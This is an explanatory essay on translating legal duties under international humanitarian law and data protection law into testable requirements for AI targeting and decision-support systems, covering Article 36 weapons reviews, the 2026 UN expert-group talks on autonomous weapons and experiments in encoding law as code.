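# Turning legal compliance into testable requirements for AI decision systems

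## Legal rules, system requirements and tests

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use, store and share information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights over that information. The General Data Protection Regulation is the main data protection law in the European Union, and it applies to hospital records and shops' customer lists as well as to software that scores job applicants.

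Both bodies of law now apply to decisions that people make with the help of artificial intelligence or leave to it, such as which vehicle to attack or whose loan application to refuse. Armed forces, regulators and developers therefore have to show that using a system is lawful, preferably before anyone uses it. They can measure how often a camera mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but they have no instrument for measuring whether the civilian harm from an attack was excessive. Turning legal compliance into testable requirements means tying legal terms such as "excessive", as far as possible, to properties that someone can measure or prove.

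### From legal text to evidence

The work follows a chain:

legal text → interpretation → requirement → test → evidence

Lawyers first interpret the legal text by stating what it requires in the situation where the system will operate. They then work with engineers to write a requirement, which states what the system must do or be, precisely enough for someone to check. A test is a procedure for checking whether the system meets the requirement, and its results are evidence for whoever has to approve the system.

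Suppose a town's by-law tells drivers to go no faster than is reasonable, and a company wants to run driverless delivery vans there. The company's lawyers conclude that 50 km/h is a reasonable top speed on the town's streets when they are dry. The engineers write a requirement that the van never exceed 50 km/h inside the town boundary. They log a van's speed on 500 trips and find that it never passed 49 km/h. Then, on an icy afternoon, the van drives past a school at 48 km/h as the children come out. This speed meets the requirement, but few courts would call it reasonable.

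The 500 trips were verification, which *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) informally defines as finding out whether a system meets its requirements. Validation checks whether the requirements capture what people wanted, which here means what the by-law demands. The van passed verification but would have failed validation, because the word "dry" was in the lawyers' advice but missing from the engineers' sentence. Another 5,000 trips compared with the same faulty number would not have exposed the mistake.

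Besides testing, Leahy and colleagues describe verification by logical proof, for which engineers write the requirement in mathematical notation, and by simulation, which suits systems whose actions could do harm in the real world. If a system is too complex for a proof, engineers can prove the property for a simplified model, but the result applies to the real system only if the model preserves the features that matter. None of these methods checks whether the requirement itself is right, so even a flawless proof that the van never exceeds 50 km/h would not have made the children outside the school any safer.

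Engineers also have to break requirements down before they can test them. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Checking that figure directly would require running unverified vehicles for a very long time, so engineers instead work out how reliable the sensors, brakes and control software must each be for the vehicle to meet it. Even a simple instruction to stop ten feet from a pedestrian involves perceiving the pedestrian, deciding to stop and stopping, and each part needs its own requirement. Daylight and major highways are the vehicle's operating conditions, the circumstances covered by the system's approval, so the accident figure does not apply to driving on a country lane at night.

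Developers used to settle legal questions at the design stage and leave them out of verification. According to Leahy and colleagues, this stops working once a system makes its own decisions, because its legality then depends on how it behaves. They admit that what people find obviously reasonable in a given situation is very hard to write down as requirements. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) describe a problem in military AI, where developers optimise systems for technical performance instead of legal compliance. They want developers to identify the legal duties in the planning phase, before design begins.

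### Rules and standards

The by-law caused trouble partly because of its form. Legal writers distinguish rules from standards, and Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, explains the difference using speed limits. "No faster than 50 km/h" is a rule because one fact, the speed, settles whether the driver broke the law. "Drive reasonably" is a standard because a judge has to apply a general principle to the weather, the traffic and the road. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone judges what they did.

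An engineer who turns a standard into a requirement therefore decides in advance what the lawmaker left to be decided when the standard is applied. This can produce errors in particular cases. A fixed limit of 50 km/h, for example, forbids a harmless 55 on an empty road at noon and permits 50 on ice. Korobkin's account helps to show when such errors are worth accepting. Rules take a lot of work to draw up but little to apply, so they suit disputes that recur in the same form. Standards do better where the relevant facts vary widely or the right answer changes over time. Rules seem to suit software that makes the same decision thousands of times a day, but a battlefield has the varied and changing facts that favour standards.

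Most law lies between pure rules and pure standards. Korobkin notes that a speed limit becomes more like a standard if courts keep excusing drivers, for instance those who were taking a sick friend to hospital. A standard can also become more like a rule. For example, the law may require landlords to provide "habitable" flats, and a court may rule that an unheated flat is uninhabitable. If courts come to treat that ruling as settling every later case of the kind, that part of the standard has become a rule. A requirement writer can then include "the flat has working heating", even though no one could write a complete requirement for "habitable". Other standards list the factors that count without fixing their weights. The list indicates what a system should measure or report, but the factors still have to be weighed.

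### Open texture

Legal rules are themselves uncertain because they are written in general words. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. He later called this feature of legal language open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had stressed cases that nobody could foresee. For example, a list of every vehicle known in 1958 would not have included delivery robots.

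Hart argued that logic cannot settle cases in the penumbra, because the dispute is over whether the word covers the case. He wrote that "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". By "classifier" he meant a judge or official. In machine learning the word means a program that sorts inputs into categories, and such a program will sort a toy car one way or the other without indicating that the law was unsettled. Someone still makes the decision Hart described, but they make it earlier, when they label the training pictures or set a threshold, and they may not know that they are deciding a legal question. Developers can handle open texture more deliberately, but they have to do so before they write the requirement.

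Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, doubted that a rule's wording settles even the core cases. In his reply, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) described patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep the memorial out. Fuller argued that people apply a rule by considering its purpose, not simply by matching words to objects. If he was right, even a test set made up of clear cases needs a lawyer's review. The same objection applies in war, where software may correctly recognise a tank on a plinth outside a museum, but the tank may still not be a lawful target.

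### The rules on attacks

The main written source for the rules on attacks is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that works to uphold IHL, publishes it in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. Customary law, which arises from the practice of states and binds them without a treaty, has similar rules on attacks. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists the treaty articles and the customary rules side by side.

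**Distinction.** Under Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52(2) sets two conditions that an object must meet to be a military objective. First, its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action. Second, destroying, capturing or neutralising it, wholly or in part, must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank in a museum is military by nature but contributes nothing to the fighting. A farm lorry contributes by its use while it carries shells to the front and stops contributing when it returns to farm work, though it may look the same to a camera in both cases.

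**Doubt about status.** Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. Article 52(3) creates a narrower presumption for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as places of worship, homes and schools. Attackers who doubt whether such an object is serving military action must presume that it is not. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. In a country where both farmers and fighters drive pick-up trucks, it is unclear whether a truck is "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", so the case falls in Hart's penumbra.

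**Proportionality.** Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the incidental civilian deaths, injuries and damage it may be expected to cause would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so one cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the attacker broke the rule. The rule is a standard that lists the factors to weigh but leaves their weights open, with no numerical threshold and no rate of exchange between lives and military gains.

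**Precautions.** Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and is not specially protected, as medical units are. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. If they learn that the target is unlawful or that the harm would be disproportionate, they must call off the attack or suspend it. Where circumstances permit, they must warn civilians whom the attack may affect. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least.

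These duties fall on people, not machines. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a UN expert group on autonomous weapons, includes provisionally agreed wording that international humanitarian law (IHL) binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals. Strictly speaking, then, software neither complies with the rule on proportionality nor breaks it. A requirement describes what the software must do so that the people who use it can comply.

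How far those people may rely on the software is in dispute. Bruun and colleagues, drawing on a 2022 workshop with 27 legal experts, report broad agreement that nothing in existing IHL stops people from using autonomous functions to inform and support their judgements. They also report a widely shared view that such reliance has limits. One reason participants gave was that some rules require judgements in context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. This was the opinion of invited experts and not a court's ruling, but it directly challenges the chain from law to evidence because it may be impossible to write an adequate requirement for some legal terms.

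### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. The GGE on LAWS uses nearly the same words, and adds that having a person set the target parameters does not by itself exclude a system from the description. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair confirmed in September 2026 that the description includes a system that picks its own targets within a category. According to Bruun and colleagues, such weapons work from target profiles, which are sets of features that their sensors can recognise, and the people who deploy one may not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when.

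A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. It may rank targets, estimate how many civilians are in a building or flag a vehicle on a screen. These systems can contribute to harm even when a person makes the decision. Assaad and Dorsey cite reports from the war in Gaza that systems built to generate large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm. Test evidence for an autonomous weapon must cover everything from the sensor to the strike, while evidence for decision support must also cover what operators do with the recommendation, including whether they have the time and information to reject it.

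Diplomats have not produced a treaty with more exact rules for autonomous weapons. Another UN transcript shows that the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. In November 2026, however, a UN conference agreed only to further talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. For now, anyone writing requirements for these weapons has to work mainly from the general rules of IHL.

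### An invented example: the camera over the road

In this invented example, an armed force has cameras trained on a road in enemy territory. Each day 1,000 vehicles use the road, 20 of them military and 980 civilian. Software examines every vehicle in the video and nominates some for attack. An operator looks at each nomination and decides whether to order a strike. To keep the counting simple, the example treats all 20 military vehicles and none of the civilian ones as lawful targets, although testers would not have these counts for a real road.

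This is a decision-support system because the operator decides. If the armed force connected the software to an armed drone that struck each nominated vehicle by itself, the combination would be an autonomous weapon system, even if the recognition code stayed the same.

A first attempt at a requirement might be "The system nominates only military vehicles." Engineers could test this immediately, but it does not match the law. A system that nominated a military ambulance would meet the requirement, even though the ambulance has special protection under IHL. The requirement also forbids the system to nominate a civilian lorry loaded with shells, which may be a lawful target. Proportionality is even harder to turn into a testable requirement. The cameras may show a truck and the house beside it, but not how many people are in the house or how losing the truck would affect the enemy's operations.

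## Deciding what must be reviewed, and when

Most states have a treaty duty to check whether a new weapon is lawful. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether the Protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to the state would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies in peacetime as well as in war. Lawyers call this check an Article 36 review, and for a military AI system it is when someone has to decide whether the test results support a legal conclusion.

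Article 36 is one sentence long and does not define its key terms, so states and scholars disagree about how far the duty extends. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines what these disagreements mean for AI.

### Who conducts the reviews

Article 36 does not require a particular body to carry out the review. According to Buchan, a state may use a standing committee, a panel set up for one weapon, a single defence official or even a battlefield commander working with a legal adviser. The reviewer must know the relevant international law and understand the weapon well enough to follow the technical evidence. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews calls for legal, military, health, arms technology and environmental experts. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review a complex AI system, because there may be no engineers at hand to explain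 it.

A state that buys a weapon has to do its own review. The ICRC's guide rules out relying on the seller's view of the law or on another state's review, and the British defence ministry said in 2016 that it reviews equipment even if another country's forces already use it. One reason is that the buyer may use the product differently. In the invented example, the company might have tested its vehicle-recognition software on motorways, while the armed force wants it for a road where farmers and soldiers drive similar trucks.

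States usually keep their reviews secret for reasons of national security, so nobody knows exactly how many states conduct them. Buchan cites two estimates. In 2015 Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote that the vast majority of states had no review procedure. In July 2019 Patrick Griffiths wrote in *The Strategist* that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. If he was right, more than 150 parties to the Protocol either conducted no reviews or kept them entirely secret. Both estimates are old, and some states have since become more open. Australia, for example, has a public guide to its procedure, dated April 2024.

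### States outside the Protocol

The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, so lawyers ask whether customary law imposes the same duty on other states. Some argue that it does, citing the Protocol's wide membership, which international courts have sometimes treated as evidence of a parallel customary rule. They also point out that states had already accepted a review duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868.

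Buchan sees two difficulties. Many parties to the Protocol probably do not conduct the reviews they owe. And when a party reviews its weapons, it may simply be obeying the treaty, so the conduct of states outside the treaty is better evidence of custom. Buchan knows of only two such states that conduct reviews, the United States and Israel. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel said in 2016 that reviews were the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but it did not say that custom required them.

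Another argument relies on the duty "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL in Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions, which also binds states outside the Protocol. The ICRC said in 2019 that this duty requires reviews too. Buchan agrees, but thinks the resulting obligation is narrower than Article 36. A state would have to review a weapon before fielding it, not while studying or developing it, and only for compliance with IHL.

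Governments still disagree about this. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the expert group's last session, Ukraine's delegate called weapons reviews "an emerging standard of international law" and added that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none. According to a UN transcript, Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol, later said that it would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations, and that accepting the group's text did not mean accepting it as settled custom.

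The United States has a separate policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and legal review. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding. Weapons that engage only targets selected by an operator are exempt from this approval. Whether a weapon needs approval therefore depends heavily on definitions, which people were still debating in July 2026. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update, at a time when "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

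### When a weapon counts as new

The duty begins with "study", which includes research that a state pays a company or university to do. Buchan thinks a light review is enough at that stage, with a more intensive one during development. If the weapon passes, the review before it enters service can be shorter. Software designed for civilian or police work comes under Article 36 once the state identifies a military use for it. If the recognition software in the invented example began as a tool for counting traffic, the duty would arise when the armed force first considered using it to find targets.

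For Buchan, an existing weapon also becomes new when someone materially changes it. If a state modifies software that defends its own networks so that it pursues attackers into theirs, the software needs another review, because it now does something the first reviewer never considered. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel does not change its function, so the drone needs no new review. The ICRC's guide similarly covers weapons modified in a way that alters their function, as well as weapons modified after passing a review.

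Some states and scholars want more than this. Australia's guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from conception through service. Buchan rejects continuous review as a legal requirement, because Article 36 applies only to what is new. His position is harder to apply to a system that keeps learning after deployment, because its behaviour may change materially without anyone deciding to modify it. Even if the law requires a fresh review only after a material change, the armed force must keep measuring the system's behaviour to know when such a change has happened.

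Buchan argues that a state must also review a weapon again when the state's international obligations change, for example because it has joined a new treaty.

### The law and the evidence

A reviewer first asks whether Article 36 applies. If it does, the reviewer looks for a specific rule that bans or restricts the weapon, then turns to general rules, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. Efficiency, cost and ethics are outside the legal review, though a ministry may examine them separately.

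The relevant law extends beyond IHL. Buchan includes human rights and environmental law, and gives the example of AI systems that watch crowded cities for threats. The cameras over the road raise similar questions, since they record 980 civilian vehicles a day. The reviewer would have to ask whether the right to privacy protects people outside the state's territory, and how far the state may restrict that right during hostilities. A state that is party to the European Convention on Human Rights might also have to apply the European Court's eight-part test for mass surveillance.

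Lawyers also disagree over the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers their case. If the clause is a separate legal standard, a reviewer might have to reject weapons that choose human targets by themselves, whatever their error rate. Buchan thinks that state practice does not support this reading and that the clause only helps interpret other rules.

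To apply any of this law, the reviewer needs technical evidence. It includes how the developers trained the system, its specifications, test results, computer models and its likely effects. Article 36 contains no pass mark, so the reviewer has to decide how much evidence is enough. AI makes this difficult in several ways, according to Buchan:

- Developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement".
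- The training data may be incomplete, biased or artificial, and the system may then act unpredictably in places unlike those in the data.
- A system that continues to learn may behave in ways that no earlier test revealed.
- An opponent may tamper with the system or disguise objects, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software takes it for a military vehicle.

Several of these problems can occur together. Suppose the recognition software identified every military lorry in its tests, but all the lorries in its training pictures were travelling in convoy. It may have learned to recognise convoys, in which case it would mistake a line of aid lorries for military ones. A reviewer who saw only the test score would have no reason to object, so the reviewer also needs to know what the pictures showed and which conditions the testers varied.

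According to Buchan, technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict the system severely or keep it out of service.

### Approving, restricting or rejecting a weapon

The words "in some or all circumstances" allow for three outcomes. If the reviewer finds no circumstance in which the expected use would be unlawful, the state may approve the weapon. If the use would be unlawful in every circumstance, the state must reject the weapon. If the use would be unlawful only in some circumstances, the state may approve the weapon with conditions that exclude those circumstances. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. The reviewer should forbid its use against people, because of the rule against unnecessary suffering, but may allow its use against structures and vehicles with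 nobody in or near them.

Reviewers can use test results to set conditions on the use of an AI system. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that selects and engages targets by itself. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they deploy it only in conditions where its use can comply with the rule on distinction. For other systems, reviewers might permit only defensive use or require a person's direct control. The ICRC's guide advises reviewers to build such conditions into the rules of engagement or operating procedures for the weapon.

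Approving a system does not make each later attack with it lawful, because distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on facts that a commander knows at the time and a reviewer cannot know years earlier. In Buchan's example, a soldier who hears a rustle and fires blindly into a wood has probably carried out an indiscriminate attack. Firing the same weapon is probably not indiscriminate if she hears movement while crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy is about to attack from that wood. A reviewer can, however, decide whether a system makes it harder for commanders to follow these rules.

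One of Buchan's examples is Where's Daddy?, a system the Israeli military has used to track people to their homes in order to strike them there. Attacking a home endangers family and neighbours, and the harm is more likely to be excessive when the target is a low-ranking fighter. Buchan argues that the review must warn commanders of these risks and require a careful assessment of civilian harm before each attack. It should also direct them to consider precautions, such as waiting until fewer civilians are nearby.

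The conditions in these two examples need different kinds of evidence. "Low speed" and "good weather" can become testable requirements once someone defines them numerically. People are responsible for assessing civilian harm before each strike, and testing the tracking software will not show whether they do this properly.

### Whether decision support needs a review

Article 36 clearly covers missiles, but it is less clear whether it covers software that recommends which building to hit, since an officer makes the decision and another machine does the damage. There are three ways to bring such software within the article.

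One argument for reviewing a decision system is that it is part of a weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a state reviewing a missile system must also consider a targeting sensor installed as part of it. Buchan applies similar reasoning to Israel's Iron Dome air defence system, which detects incoming projectiles, predicts where they will land and fires interceptors in one uninterrupted sequence. The argument is weaker for the cameras over the road, because an operator considers each nomination before anyone fires.

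Buchan mainly argues that targeting software is a "means" of warfare. He adopts a definition from a 2003 article by Justin McClelland, under which a means is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. He applies it to Where's Daddy? and two other Israeli systems, as journalists have described them. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as military objectives. Analysts check the suggestions and officers choose the targets, but Buchan still considers all three systems means of warfare because they help the armed force find what it attacks.

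The third way is to look at how the armed force fights. A "method" of warfare is a general way of using weapons or equipment, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones. Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2020 that decision-support systems need a review because they amount to methods of warfare, whether or not they are also means.

The wider readings are open to doubt. Lawyers used to treat "means" and "weapons" as much the same thing. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 US Army regulation limited a weapon system's components to those that directly injure or damage. The definition of "means" needs a boundary, since almost anything an army owns can affect its ability to attack. Buchan excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate. Yet he also relies on two researchers who would require review of any surveillance system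 that processes information used in targeting, which could cover mapping software, since planners use maps to choose targets. The boundary is much less uncertain for the cameras over the road, whose software serves only to nominate vehicles for attack. If "means" covers any equipment besides weapons, it is hard to see why it would not cover that software.

If the software is not a weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 does not oblige anyone to examine its test results before the armed force starts using it. The people who plan and order attacks must still verify targets and take precautions, but they would have to judge the software's reliability during operations. By Buchan's own account, commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to make that judgment.

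### The UN expert group's elements of September 2026

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a report on 4 September 2026 (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning agreed components of a document whose legal status states had not yet decided. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations.

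The elements apply to lethal autonomous weapon systems, which paragraph 25 describes. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes and analyses the adopted wording. That wording follows the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but adds that the system can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life, and refers to weapons and technological components "operating together". It does not cover decision-support systems such as the cameras over the road, so if Article 36 did not cover them either, the elements would not fill the gap.

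Sari points out that the new wording may still bring more equipment into reviews. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS referred to a "functionally integrated combination", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said the new phrase means the same thing, but Sari is not convinced. In a modern network, different sensors may find and confirm a target on different days, and a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could contribute to one. States might then have to review it under Article 36. For example, an armed force's cameras might need a review just because they could be connected to an autonomous drone.

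Paragraph 37 of the final text covers legal reviews. These were in paragraph 39 of the draft that states debated earlier that week, and the group changed more than the numbering between the two versions. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, Austria complained that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced partly fundamental changes at the last minute. The draft wording discussed below therefore shows where states disagreed about reviews and testing, but it cannot be taken as what they agreed.

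The draft called for a review when someone modified an existing autonomous weapon and the change had a "substantial" impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Mexico said it shared the concerns of Belgium and others about that word. Mozambique and the United Kingdom preferred "material". The British delegate called it the more familiar standard in legal reviews, and it is also Buchan's test. The difference could matter for a small adjustment to software. Suppose engineers lower the confidence score at which the system nominates a vehicle, and it then nominates two more civilian vehicles a day out of 980. Someone could argue that this impact is not substantial, but it is easier to show that it is material, because a reviewer who had known of it might have imposed different conditions.

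The draft asked states to assess how a system was likely to perform, including through simulations. Australia wanted to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations". Mexico and Ukraine also supported realistic simulation, and Ukraine's delegate said it must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Mexico said it could accept the ICRC's proposed wording on how representative the tests are. The United Kingdom asked for simulations only "when necessary", since other methods might establish the system's performance. That is reasonable for a simple system that engineers can test fully on a range, but less convincing for one that will meet situations too dangerous or too rare to stage.

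The draft required systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Australia, France and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", and the United Kingdom proposed "sufficiently predictable". Australia's delegate explained that a system has to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its effects within international humanitarian law. A strict reader could say that no machine-learning system meets the unqualified requirement. But a qualifier lets each state decide how much predictability is adequate, so one state could approve a weapon that another rejects on the same evidence. Engineers call a system "traceable" if they can reconstruct how it reached its output. The British delegate also wanted to drop that word because "explainable" largely covered it.

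The chair described the outcome to the preparatory meeting in broader terms, saying that the adopted elements include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. He said these rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. His summary mentions neither predictability nor explainability. A reviewer must still decide who has to understand the system, how well, and what would prove it. Campaigners for a treaty had wanted more. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

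### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

The expert group recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. The conference ended on 21 November 2026 by giving the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the group will also recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

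Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that delegates weakened the mandate during the final night. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m., the text still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference had been removed. Because the group decides by consensus, any state can block a binding outcome.

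Reviewers must therefore continue to work from Article 36, or from national policy in states outside the Protocol, without an agreed standard for testing autonomous weapons. A weapon that a state approves in 2027 may still be in service when a new instrument is ready, and if that instrument binds the state, the weapon will need another review. Buchan notes that some states already consider likely changes in the law, to avoid paying for weapons they may soon have to restrict or give up.

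## Choosing an interpretation before writing the requirement

Because states have not agreed on a testing standard for autonomous weapons, each armed force has to decide what the general words of IHL mean for a particular system. Regulators and companies face the same task with data protection law. This interpretation supplies most of a requirement's legal content. Suppose a team decides that there is "doubt" about a lorry whenever the recognition software is less than 95% confident that it is military. Engineers can write and test that requirement, and the threshold may stay in the software for years without anyone remembering that it is a legal interpretation.

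### How people encode the same law differently

A speed limit is a rule rather than a standard, so it should be among the easiest laws to turn into code. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) by having 52 programmers each write software that issued mock speeding tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. They all received the same record of a Toyota Prius's speeds on an hour-long commute, along with the speed limits on the route.

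Three groups wrote programs to issue tickets, each under different instructions. The first had to implement "the letter of the law" and the second its intent. The third received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked for accuracy, and a briefing on it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* reports that the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

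The programmers could not disagree about the car's speed or the limit, but they had to decide what counted as one offence. If a sensor takes a reading every second and the car stays above the limit for ten minutes, the driver has committed either one offence or 600. Legislators never had to settle this, because a police officer with a speed gun does not track a car continuously. The programmers also had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses, such as when hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set to it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no. The other would agree only if she could build in an exemption for herself.

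Lawyers might agree more often than these programmers, who had no legal training. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding legislation*, asked legally trained participants to turn parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 into code. They concluded that the work needs experts in the subject, statutory interpretation and programming, and that both people and software should check the result. Even with these measures, some difficulties remain because nobody can foresee the facts of every case.

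*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports how closely three experienced coders agreed in an experiment where they encoded the same provisions of that Act in a logical notation. They first worked independently, then settled on a common set of terms (the named facts that the rules use) and wrote the rules independently again.

| What the coders wrote | Agreement when fully independent | Agreement after settling the terms |
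|---|---|---|
| Terms, exact match | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms, same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Rules, exact match | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules, same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

These percentages are rough because there were only three coders, but agreeing on vocabulary clearly helped, and it takes little effort. Even so, about half or more of the rules still differed in meaning. Coders who agree on what "published work" means can disagree about which exception overrides which rule.

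Language models now produce encodings much faster than people do, but their encodings also disagree. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares nine language-model encodings of ten provisions of EU law. The study's software matched up the conditions in each pair of encodings, searched for combinations of facts for which the two would give different results, and described some of these cases in ordinary language. Encodings with similar structures did not reliably give the same results, so a reviewer cannot check an encoding by comparing its structure with another's. Some of the disagreements matched controversies in legal commentaries.

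The models had only the text of each provision, while a lawyer would also have consulted other sources, so some of the disagreements may reflect missing information. A language model also did the matching, and the researchers could not guarantee that its matches were correct. The method is still useful because a lawyer can look at the disputed cases without trusting any of the encodings. For the cameras over the road, one version might treat a farm lorry as a military objective only while it carries shells, and another for as long as the army uses it. The two versions would classify an empty lorry differently when it is driving back to the depot for another load. The lawyer can then decide how to classify that lorry before the software has to process such a case.

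*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes language models that tend to interpret the same instructions differently, including a rule to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". If a team lets a model apply a written rule directly, replacing that model with another could therefore change the interpretation even if nobody edits the rule.

### From a rule to a list of choices

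Lawyers and engineers once saw coding a law as mostly literal translation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, describe how researchers have come to doubt this and to adopt deliberate strategies of interpretation instead. A team can make its choices deliberately by following four steps:

1. Split the rule into separate conditions.
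2. Mark each condition as factual or evaluative.
3. Choose a treatment for each evaluative condition.
4. Record the choice, the reasons for it and who had the authority to make it.

The presumption of civilian use in Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I applies to a farm lorry on the road if the lorry is normally dedicated to civilian purposes and there is doubt whether it is being used to make an effective contribution to military action. The second condition needs to be split into what the lorry is doing, whether that contributes effectively to military action, and how sure the attacker has to be.

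A condition is factual if people who agree on what the words mean could settle it by finding out more. Whether the lorry is carrying shells is factual, even if a tarpaulin hides the load from the cameras. A condition is evaluative if people could know all the facts and still disagree about whether it is met. For example, people could all know that the lorry is carrying 40 sacks of potatoes and one box of rifle cartridges, and still disagree about whether this is an "effective contribution". Hart's penumbra contains many such cases.

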